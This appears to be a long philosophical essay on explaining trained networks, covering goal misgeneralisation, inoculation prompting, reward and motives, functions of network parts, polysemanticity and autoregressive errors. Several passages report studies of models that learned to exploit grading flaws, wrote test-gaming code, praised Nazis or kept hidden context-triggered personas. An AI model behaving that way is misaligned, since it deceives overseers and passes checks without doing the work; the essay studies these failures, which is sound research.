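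Langosco and colleagues conclude that two conditions are necessary for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. These conditions are not sufficient, because the network might still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome mostly depends on inductive bias. A different learning method can apparently change the outcome. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with another algorithm learned to go for the coin after it had continued to learn on the test levels without any information about reward. That agent had also seen levels in which the coin was not at the end, so the algorithm was not the only difference.

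### The same answers with a different prompt

Later experiments with language models varied the training environment by changing only the instructions that precede the answers in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

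This instruction to show a trait is called an inoculation prompt, and it makes the model less likely to learn that trait. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test the role of earlier learning, they first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit instruction did, though "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. "You are Bob" did not have this effect before the model had learned the association. So the full set of training examples and the objective do not determine what a model will learn, because that also depends on what it has learned before.

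Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, in effect trained a model on the two-cue example. The model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. It could rely on the topic, the sentiment, or both. In the test data the relation between topic and sentiment was reversed, and accuracy fell. When the training prompts said that reviews in the ambiance category had higher scores, the model relied much less on the topic in the test, and the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

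The technique also helped when all the programs in the training data cheated. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on solutions that returned the expected answer to the visible test but would fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. They think it learned the syntax of the programs and how to follow instructions, while the prompt accounted for the cheating.

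They also offer a rough formula. Write T for how strongly a model shows some trait:

change in T without the prompt = k × (T in the training answers − T of the original model with the prompt)

where k measures how far the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose the training answers show a trait at 90 on a scale of 100, and the original model shows it at 10 normally and at 80 when the prompt asks for it. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the trait by only 10 points, from 10 to 20, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 90. In a test with 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was consistently close to 1. As the formula implies, prompts that brought out the trait more strongly in the original model usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

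The formula also predicts side effects. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, and when Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness, it failed to learn the empathy they wanted. Small changes in wording also mattered. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

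### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Inoculation attracted attention mainly as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning users have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this broader misbehaviour by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, though the models still learned to write insecure code.

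*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the same problem in models that learned, during reinforcement learning, to exploit flaws in how their work was graded. Inoculation prompts reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the prompts interrupt an association, formed when the model first learned from text, between exploiting such flaws and being misaligned in general. They also tried a more usual remedy, safety training on chat-like prompts. This removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

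These results leave open whether the inoculated models had lost the bad behaviour or had learned to show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models often still showed it in some contexts. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which it took on the persona of Hitler, and inoculated it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. After inoculation it rarely did so, and in four of ten training runs it never did. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some runs, the persona also returned when the model was told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

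Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on its own outputs, which may help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data also helped. These experiments imitated parts of reinforcement learning, not the full procedure. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did use reinforcement learning, and found that misalignment developed in qualitatively different ways in different runs, while the ability to follow instructions rose steadily in all of them.

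The same kind of dependence on context can arise without any special prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. One of the models, GPT-4o, gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The training data explain this pattern, since all the fish recipes contained poison and none of the others did. But someone who knew only that most of the recipes were good might have expected milder bad behaviour in every context.

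Ku and colleagues caution that a model may fail a test because of the question's wording even though it has the ability being tested. These experiments show that a model can also pass a test merely because the wording lacks a trigger. Any finite set of questions tests the learned function on only some inputs, and may miss the ones that matter. Looking inside the network can help. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce just before the model answers. Prompts that brought the activations closer to those of the inoculated training context also brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of activations predicted this effect better than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is a correlation from one family of models and two behaviours. If it holds up, researchers will need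 to examine the network to know which inputs count as "like" the training environment.

### Whether reward tells us what a network is after

A dispute about the motives of more capable systems raises some of the same issues. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim to get reward. On his account, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If moving right led to the coin, the agent becomes more likely to move right. The agent does not need to represent the coin, let alone the reward, for this to happen.

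Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, try to predict motives from what training favours. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), they reason that a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that motive. Several different motives meet this condition. A system might want reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward in training as a means to some long-term goal. It might also have a set of narrower drives that together earn a high reward. All of these can produce the same behaviour in training, so predicting a system's motives also requires assumptions about which ones training is likely to reach in the first place.

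The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Turner denies that an agent's aim can be inferred from its reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that it can. In the two-cue example, weights of 2 and 0 have the same loss as weights of 0 and 2, as one would expect from Turner's argument. But weights of −2 and 0 get every label wrong and have a much higher loss, 2.127. Similarly, the selection in CoinRun rules out an agent that avoids coins, but not one that seeks the coin, the wall or simply the right-hand side. How useful the behavioural selection model is therefore depends on how well its further assumptions, which are about inductive bias, narrow down the remaining candidates.

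A related method infers the objective from behaviour. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, another network that scores answers, so even the developers may not know exactly what they are rewarding. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe such a reward in a few plain phrases. They save copies of the chat model throughout training and give another language model samples of how its answers changed. That model proposes descriptions, such as "increase response length and verbosity", and the method keeps the one that best accounts for the part of the reward still unexplained. It then checks that other models can use the description to score answers consistently and that the scores follow a regular trend over training, and repeats the process.

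To evaluate a set of descriptions, Chen and colleagues train a new model on them and score it with the original reward. It consistently reached more than 90% of the score of a model trained on the original reward. In a case study with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, the method found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model to list objectives from a sample of answers never found one. People had more trouble using the descriptions. When shown example answers that illustrated one objective, they picked the right one of four descriptions 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

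Chen and colleagues say they want to find the objectives a model has learned, but their method mostly reveals what the reward model favours. Two networks can earn the same reward while computing different functions, like the classifiers with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), and comparing their scores would not distinguish them. The method does use the model's own answers to decide what to describe, but if those answers all come from situations like the training data, they can't show what the model would do when two rewarded features no longer occur together.

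### Whether the gap calls for another level

Supporters of a selection level can point to the CoinRun agents. One agent ran past coins, while another, trained with randomly placed coins in a small share of its levels, usually went for them. A description of each network's weights would show how it produces its behaviour. But the two learned functions differ because the second agent's training environment sometimes rewarded reaching a coin that it would have missed by only running right. The explanation has to refer to a past environment, as it does for a habit that a language model keeps from its training text.

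Defenders of three levels can again put the learned function under "what" and the training environment under "why". In the first agent's training levels, moving right always led to the coin, so the function was fully suited to its task there. Defenders would then have to say separately whether the function suits the environment where people now use the network. This is more complicated than Marr's examples, but it doesn't require a fourth kind of question.

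If we accept the reply, we cannot fill in the "what" by reading the objective. An analyst who took "get the coin" as the function of the CoinRun agent would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from the training levels. The analyst would have to test the agent on levels where the coin is not at the end, or examine its activations. With the inoculated models, the analyst would also have to treat the prompts as part of the environment, because answers that cheat are evidence of a different function when the user asked for cheating than when the user asked for a working program.

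A selection level has its own difficulty. If it consists of the objective and the environment, it explains why the CoinRun agent learned something that leads to coins in the training levels, but not why it learned to move right rather than to seek the coin. It also explains why the classifier's weights grow, but not why the larger cue gets nine tenths of the score. Both explanations lack inductive bias, which includes the architecture, the learning rule and the starting weights. Supporters could add these to the level, but it would then contain the whole training recipe and would no longer be specifically about what training favoured. Otherwise, they would have to accept that the level explains which functions were acceptable in training, and that a developmental explanation is needed to show which of them the network acquired.

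## Whether training gives the parts of a network functions

Interpretability papers often describe the parts of a network by purpose, such as by calling a neuron a curve detector or concluding that an attention head is for copying names. "Function" here means the job of a part, not the mapping that the whole network computes. A researcher could base a claim about a part's function on what the part does now or on why training produced it, and philosophers of biology have a theory of function for each.

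### Pumping and thumping

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole (its causal-role function). Pumping qualifies because it contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. But the investigator chooses the capacity. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, notes that on such views the thumping could count as the heart's function for someone who builds stethoscopes.

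Selected-effects theories use history to exclude the heart's thumping from its functions. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) gives the example of the honeybee's stinger. Someone who says that its function is to protect the colony seems to be explaining why bees have stingers. An effect cannot bring about its own cause, but stingers protected colonies in the past, and bees have them today as a result. These theories also account for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because past hearts were selected for pumping.

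Larry Wright's 1970s account of function required only that a past effect of a thing help explain why the thing is still there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a hose leaking gas in a laboratory. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to repair the hose, so the leak persists because of its effect, yet nobody would call knocking out scientists its function. In the 1980s, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently excluded such cases by requiring selection. The leak fails this requirement because no process favoured the leaking hose over a sound one for what the leak did.

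The usual experiments on networks establish causal-role functions. Ablation removes a component, and patching replaces its activations with those from a different input. Both show what the output depends on now. In the modular-addition network, for example, ablation showed that each of the five main frequencies contributes to the addition. The embedding matrix also contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. Ablating it could confirm that it contributes little now, but could not show whether it was useful earlier in training or never had a use.

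Even a large effect can be misleading about a part's function. Elber-Dorozko describes how Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscientific methods to a microprocessor that ran three video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. Each of these transistors contributes to starting Donkey Kong, so calling it "for Donkey Kong" is true as a claim about its causal role in that narrow capacity. But nobody designed a transistor for that game, so the same description is false as an explanation of why the transistor is there.

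InceptionV1's curve detector and the hand-built copy differ in the same way. They have much the same causal role, but only the original came from training. The original's neurons can have selected-effects functions as well only if training is a kind of selection.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Natural selection needs organisms that vary, offspring that inherit some of the variation, and variants that survive or reproduce at different rates. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, find all three in the research field of deep learning, not inside a network. Algorithms vary from paper to paper, researchers inherit methods from earlier papers, and some methods spread while others disappear. For example, activation functions that set negative inputs to zero have become more common than an older S-shaped function.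 They treat gradient descent as development, like the growth of blood vessels towards tissue that needs oxygen. On their analogy, selection could give a function to a type of architecture, but not directly to an individual neuron.

Training a single network only partly resembles natural selection. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, which is something like inheritance. The random starting weights supply some variation, but after that, gradient descent calculates each change instead of trying out random ones and keeping the good ones.

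This difference matters less to the result than one might expect. Suppose half of a population has the weight w + d and the other half w − d, and each leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness F. The average weight in the next generation is

w + d × [F(w + d) − F(w − d)] / [F(w + d) + F(w − d)]

If d is small and fitness is e^(−loss), this is approximately

w − d² × slope of the loss

which is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of d². With a loss of (w − 3)², a starting weight of 0 and d = 0.1, the gradient step is 0.06 and the population's average moves by 0.054. But the population got there because half of its members had the worse weight and left fewer offspring. Gradient descent reached nearly the same place without producing a worse variant at all.

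Garson's theory of function helps to decide whether this matters. He studies brains, where synapses form and disappear within a lifetime but do not reproduce, so he defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention within a biological population". On his working definition, members of a population must affect one another's chances of persisting. Rocks on a beach are therefore not a population, even if hard ones outlast soft ones, because how long one rock lasts does not affect the others.

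His main example of selection between synapses comes from the visual cortex of kittens. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells there respond to both eyes. If experimenters keep one of a newborn kitten's eyes closed for the first few months, most cells come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone cannot explain the loss, because kittens raised in the dark keep roughly the normal share of cells that respond to both eyes. The connections from the closed eye disappear because those from the open eye are active, and the two may be competing for a limited supply of a chemical that synapses need to survive.

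Garson contrasts selection with neural construction, in which activity makes useful connections grow without eliminating any rivals. For instance, when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them may get stronger. He calls construction "directed" because the brain mostly builds connections that it is likely to use. A bare gradient step looks much more like construction than like selection.

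The full training recipe can still include competition. Suppose two units share the task of producing the output 1. Each receives an input of size g and multiplies it by an incoming and an outgoing weight, both equal to u, so it contributes gu². Write e for the remaining error, which is 1 minus the two contributions. With a loss of e²/2 and weight decay of strength λ, each training step multiplies a unit's weights by

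1 + η(ge − λ)

A unit therefore grows while ge is greater than λ and shrinks when ge is smaller. Let λ be 0.08, and let g be 1 for one unit and 0.8 for the other. Alone, the weaker unit would grow until the error fell to 0.1, and it would then persist. When the stronger unit is also present, it pushes the error down to 0.08. The weaker unit's ge is then 0.064, which is below λ, so that unit shrinks toward zero.

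The remaining error is the scarce resource here, and the weaker unit disappears because of the stronger one, as the closed eye's connections do in the kittens. In this respect the units are more like Garson's synapses than like the rocks. Without weight decay, both units would stop growing once the error reached zero, and both would remain, which is closer to construction. So whether training selects among the parts of a network depends partly on the training method.

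Directed change does not rule out selection either. Garson says that synapse selection does not strictly require random variation, because the brain could grow synapses in response to activity and then eliminate some through competition. A bigger obstacle is the word "biological" in his definition. He restricts the theory to living systems because it is a theory of biological function, so applying it to a network means extending it. But his more important reason for excluding the rocks is that they do not affect one another's persistence, and that reason does not exclude a network's units.

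Millikan's work offers another way for parts of a network to have functions, one that does not require competition inside the network. A chameleon may produce a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The new pattern has a "derived" function of concealing the animal because selection favoured the mechanism that produces patterns for concealment, even though it never favoured that particular pattern. A neuron could similarly derive a function from a training procedure that engineers kept because it produces useful neurons. Garson objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a derived function comes from. A brain area that recognises written words might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations. A neuron in a chat model raises the same problem, since its function might come from a procedure for lowering a loss or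 from a company's procedure for making a helpful product.

### Functions that involve the world

Some philosophers, including Coelho Mollo and Millière in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), use selected-effects functions to argue that the internal states of language models can be about things in the world. The vector grounding problem is whether a network's activations refer to anything by themselves, or only because people interpret its words. The paper replies to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps an undersea cable, learns the statistics of two castaways' messages, and begins to answer in their place. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it.

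Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gives it the function of doing so. They argue that language models can carry the information indirectly, because their training text comes from people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

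The history is needed to make error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. But a neuron that has the function of detecting edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge. Next-token prediction gives a language model a standard of success only within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. They argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it produces false ones. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can temporarily give a model such a function.

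*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) supports the claim, which it credits to Patrick Butlin, that pre-training on next-token prediction is not enough, because a model could learn to predict text well even if none of the expressions in the text referred to anything. The paper also argues that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a comparatively marginal procedure, made the difference between a model that represents the world and one that doesn't, when pre-training is responsible for most of the model's abilities. The argument about pre-training is persuasive when applied to functions, because the loss doesn't distinguish a true sentence from an equally probable false one. The argument about fine-tuning is weaker, because on Garson's theory retaining a part for its effect gives it a function, however little the retention changes the system's abilities.

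Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the fine-tuned model depends on the raters for its connection with the world. He argues that theories of this kind became credible through their application to animals without language, for which selection depended on feeding and fleeing. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry, but a model that gives the wrong height for a mountain loses reward only if a rater notices. Truth and the raters' approval also mostly coincide in training, so the training history does not clearly settle whether the model's function is to produce truth or approval. Rewards that do not depend on human judgement partly avoid the objection. When a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes a test, running the program determines the reward, although the only part of the world involved is then a computer.

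The type of training might also affect what kind of function a system can have. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, does not. Systems trained either way learn to give selected outputs in response to inputs. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, so the system it produces can act now to get better results later.

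### Adaptationism

Even if training is selection, it may not have favoured every part of a network. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the same point about organisms in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome built on round arches has them, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing a story about the advantage of each, without considering that some traits might be by-products.

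Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes three views that such criticism tends to conflate. The right-hand column gives each view's counterpart for networks.

| | In biology | For trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is powerful enough to predict and explain most traits by itself | The objective and environment by themselves explain most features |
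| Explanatory | Apparent design is the central problem of biology, and selection solves it | The central problem is why networks do their tasks so well, and selection by training solves it |
| Methodological | Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms | Asking what a feature is good for is the best way to study it |

Godfrey-Smith argues that none of these views implies another. Richard Dawkins, for example, is not troubled by the theory that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from random mutation and drift. Even if selection accounts for only 1% of molecular change, he can say that this 1% explains eyes and wings. Similarly, someone could accept that most of a network's weights still reflect their random starting values while maintaining that training explains the few regularities that make the network work. A researcher can also start by asking what a feature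 is for and conclude that it has no function.

Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, accepts that the three views are logically independent but argues that defences of the other two rely on the explanatory one. She criticises, for example, a test of empirical adaptationism by the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. They compare a model that includes only selection with one that also includes factors such as mutation and drift. If the simpler model predicts a trait about as well, they count selection as a sufficient explanation of it.

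Novick considers a species divided into partly isolated groups. By chance, one group drifts through a stage of lower fitness and comes within reach of a better trait. Selection then perfects the trait, and migration spreads it to the other groups. A model with selection alone predicts the outcome correctly, but only drift explains how the trait came within reach. She argues that anyone who calls selection sufficient is treating questions about outcomes as more important than questions about process. She also distinguishes between asking why a trait evolved instead of the available alternatives and asking why it evolved instead of alternatives that could never have appeared.

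Novick's distinction is useful for networks whether or not there is only one kind of adaptationism. Weight decay is a good explanation of why the modular-addition network ended up with the trigonometric procedure instead of its memorised answers, because both were available. But the reason it did not use some other procedure may be that the architecture could not represent it, or that gradient descent could not reach it from those starting weights. The objective explains neither of these. Novick's conclusion that there is only one kind of adaptationism depends more on her definition, since she counts a claim as adaptationist only if adaptationism's traditional rivals could not accept it too.

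### Radiators and lightbulbs

By-products cause a problem for researchers who use one trained system to explain another. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to model how it does so. The radiator emits heat just as well and behaves like the bulb in some ways, since both warm up when connected to electricity. But the bulb produces heat through a mechanism made for giving light, in which current passes through a thin wire inside a glass bulb, and someone optimising a device for heat alone is unlikely to think of that mechanism.

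She thinks the method that Yamins and colleagues used to study vision is promising when the brain capacity being studied is the result of a distinct process of optimisation, and otherwise misleading. For example, evolution did not adapt human brains for chess, so a program built only to play chess would probably work differently from the brain of a human player.

She argues that choosing too narrow a capacity is a related mistake. Telling zebras from tigers was useful to our ancestors, so this ability is not a mere by-product. But a network trained only on that task might learn to call everything black and white a zebra. People could not rely on this rule, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Yamins and colleagues' task may be similarly unrepresentative, because it used images of objects on backgrounds that did not match them, whereas people learn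 to recognise objects in their usual surroundings.

One reply is that the networks do predict the brain's activity. Yamins and colleagues' network predicted 48.5% of the variance in the responses of individual IT neurons, about twice as much as other models. Elber-Dorozko answers that different computations can easily be correlated if they deal with the same inputs and outputs. She and Yonatan Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that contained no estimates of how valuable each action was, yet standard analyses wrongly identified such estimates in it. She uses a system's history as evidence of how it works, alongside anatomy and recordings, but does not think history settles the question, because systems with different histories may work alike. Models optimised for a single capacity have sometimes succeeded, such as Jeffress's account of how birds locate sounds.

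The argument also applies when researchers use a small network to understand a large one. Nanda and colleagues trained a network only to add. A language model that can add learned to do so while learning to predict all kinds of text. Text contains sums, so training probably favoured correct answers to some extent, and the case is closer to the zebras and tigers than to the lightbulb. But the language model might still add in a way that training on addition alone would not favour.

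Emergent misalignment looks more like the lightbulb's heat. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes praised Nazis, though no training example rewarded that. If the praise is a by-product, a model trained directly to praise Nazis could behave similarly for different reasons, and a remedy that worked on that model might fail on the one trained on code.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

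Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make networks hard to interpret because their activity could mean any of several things. Two sets of experiments suggest different reasons why they exist.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of numbers, called features, through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. In one experiment the network had five features and only two hidden units. When every feature was always present, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90% it stored all five, so the features had to share units. In a variant with a non-linear hidden layer, neurons went from representing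 one feature each to representing several as the features became rarer.

A case with two equally important features and one hidden unit is small enough to calculate. The unit can store both as h = x₁ − x₂. The network then reads h as the first feature if it is positive, and −h as the second feature if it is negative. This works perfectly unless both features are present. Suppose each is present with probability p and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then

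both features share the unit: p²/3

only the first is stored, and the network guesses the average of the second: p/3 − p²/4

At p = 0.1 the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. At p = 1 it is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 without it. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

On this account, training favours storing more features than the network has neurons, which makes some neurons polysemantic. The overlap itself only causes errors, and the network would do better with a separate neuron for each feature if it had enough. In this respect the overlap resembles a spandrel, an unavoidable by-product of something useful.

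Victor Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is enough space for every feature. They trained a similar network with at least as many hidden units as features, presented the features one at a time, and penalised the total activity of the hidden units. Each feature starts with small random connections to all the units. Training strengthens these connections in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. The largest connection therefore keeps growing and the others vanish, until each feature depends on a single unit.

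With m units, two features have a 1 in m chance of settling on the same one. Half the time their connections have the same sign, so they interfere with each other and training separates them. The other half of the time the signs are opposite, as in h = x₁ − x₂. Sharing then does no harm, because the two features never appear together. For n features, the expected number of shared pairs is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n(n − 1)/(4m)

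With 256 features and 1,024 units, this gives about 16 pairs of features that share a unit, even though three quarters of the units are unused. The trained networks matched this estimate closely. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity. The network can meet the objective equally well whether or not features share a unit, so the starting weights determine the outcome, as they did for the classifier with two cues that always agreed.

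Ablation cannot distinguish the two kinds of sharing, because removing the unit harms both features in either case. The causal roles are the same and only the histories differ. But researchers can change these networks and train them again, and the two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If sharing saves space | If sharing is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Add units until there are more than enough for all the features | Sharing disappears | Sharing becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/m |
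| Choose starting weights so that no two features favour the same unit | Sharing develops anyway | Sharing does not develop |
| Stop two features from sharing in the finished network | The error rises, because one feature has to go | The error stays the same, because one feature can move to an idle unit |

The general method is to vary whatever is thought to have made a feature worthwhile and see whether the feature changes too. This is harder to do with a large language model. Nobody has a complete list of the model's features, so researchers cannot easily tell whether it has enough units for all of them, and each retraining is expensive. Lecomte and colleagues also point out that the two causes can operate in the same network, so the answer may differ from one neuron to the next.

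## How much the objective and the data predict

Lecomte and colleagues could distinguish between two explanations of shared neurons because each predicted a different result of retraining. A selection level would be easier to defend if the objective and the data often led to predictions that nobody would have made from the users' task or the mechanism. Several groups claim to have made such predictions about language models' mistakes, the arrangement of their activations and how they learn from examples in a prompt. Some of these predictions also depend on the architecture, or on numbers that researchers fitted to the results.

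### Mistakes that follow from predicting text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict where language models would fail from what they were trained to do, which is next-token prediction, also called autoregression. They compare this to predicting that birds that bury seeds will have good spatial memory. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on spatial memory tests than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds.

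The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derives the predictions from Bayes' rule. When a model has to turn an input into an output, such as a coded message into plain English, the best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text. Only one candidate fits, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's first factor is only an estimate. If that estimate is even slightly above zero for wrong candidates, a common one can score higher than the right one.

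In one test, the correct decoding was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". As an invented example, suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.01 for "changed", but "changed" is 200 times as probable in such a sentence. The two products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, which favors the wrong word.

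McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. They expected the same for tasks that are common in the training text, because a model's estimates of fit should be poorer for rare tasks. They expected the input's probability to matter less often, since networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. They tested five models on eleven tasks through online interfaces, without using the weights. The table gives some results for GPT-4 as it was in 2023, using the counting figures that Ku and colleagues report.

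| Task | Condition expected to be easier | Condition expected to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% when the answer is 30 | 17% when the answer is 29 |
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a probable sentence | 13% when it is an improbable one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a probable sentence | 53% when it is an improbable one |
| Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | 83% when the answer is a probable sentence | 2% when it is an improbable one |
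| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |

The ciphers shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The most common shifts in a large collection of web text are 1, 3 and 13; 13 is common because puzzle forums use it to hide hints. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other, although the same method works for every shift. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations, as one would expect if it relied only on P(output). For example, it decoded a message about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

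The objective explains why probability matters, but the details of these predictions come from the data. Only counts of actual text can explain why 30 is easier than 29, or a shift of 13 easier than 12. Objectives other than next-token prediction would also support such predictions. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of its output, and any statistical learner to be sensitive to the frequency of its tasks. The architecture seems to matter less for this kind of behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examines how far word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity of meaning explain what models do at each point in training. As its title indicates, models of different designs and sizes go through the same phases.

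However, the derivation doesn't predict how large the effects will be, because that depends on how poor the network's estimates are. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, though it too did best at 13. Network size is probably part of the reason for such differences. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues in which only large enough models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the training data. Until a model has learned the frequent tasks well, they dominate each training step, and a small model has no capacity left for the rare ones.

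### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy and colleagues had published their hypotheses a year earlier and could now test them on a new kind of model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on shift-13 ciphers still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

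The effect of task frequency was much weaker. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 better than one with a shift of 12 when the answers were fairly improbable. It used far more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same, but not on those of the other three tasks.

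McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect a reasoning model in two ways. It could bias the text of the reasoning, or it could bias the choice between possible answers, if the model tends to choose those that look plausible. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but other developers show their models' reasoning. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 often expressed doubt about their decodings because the result "does not make sense in English". This fits the second suggestion, although R1 went on to decode its message correctly.

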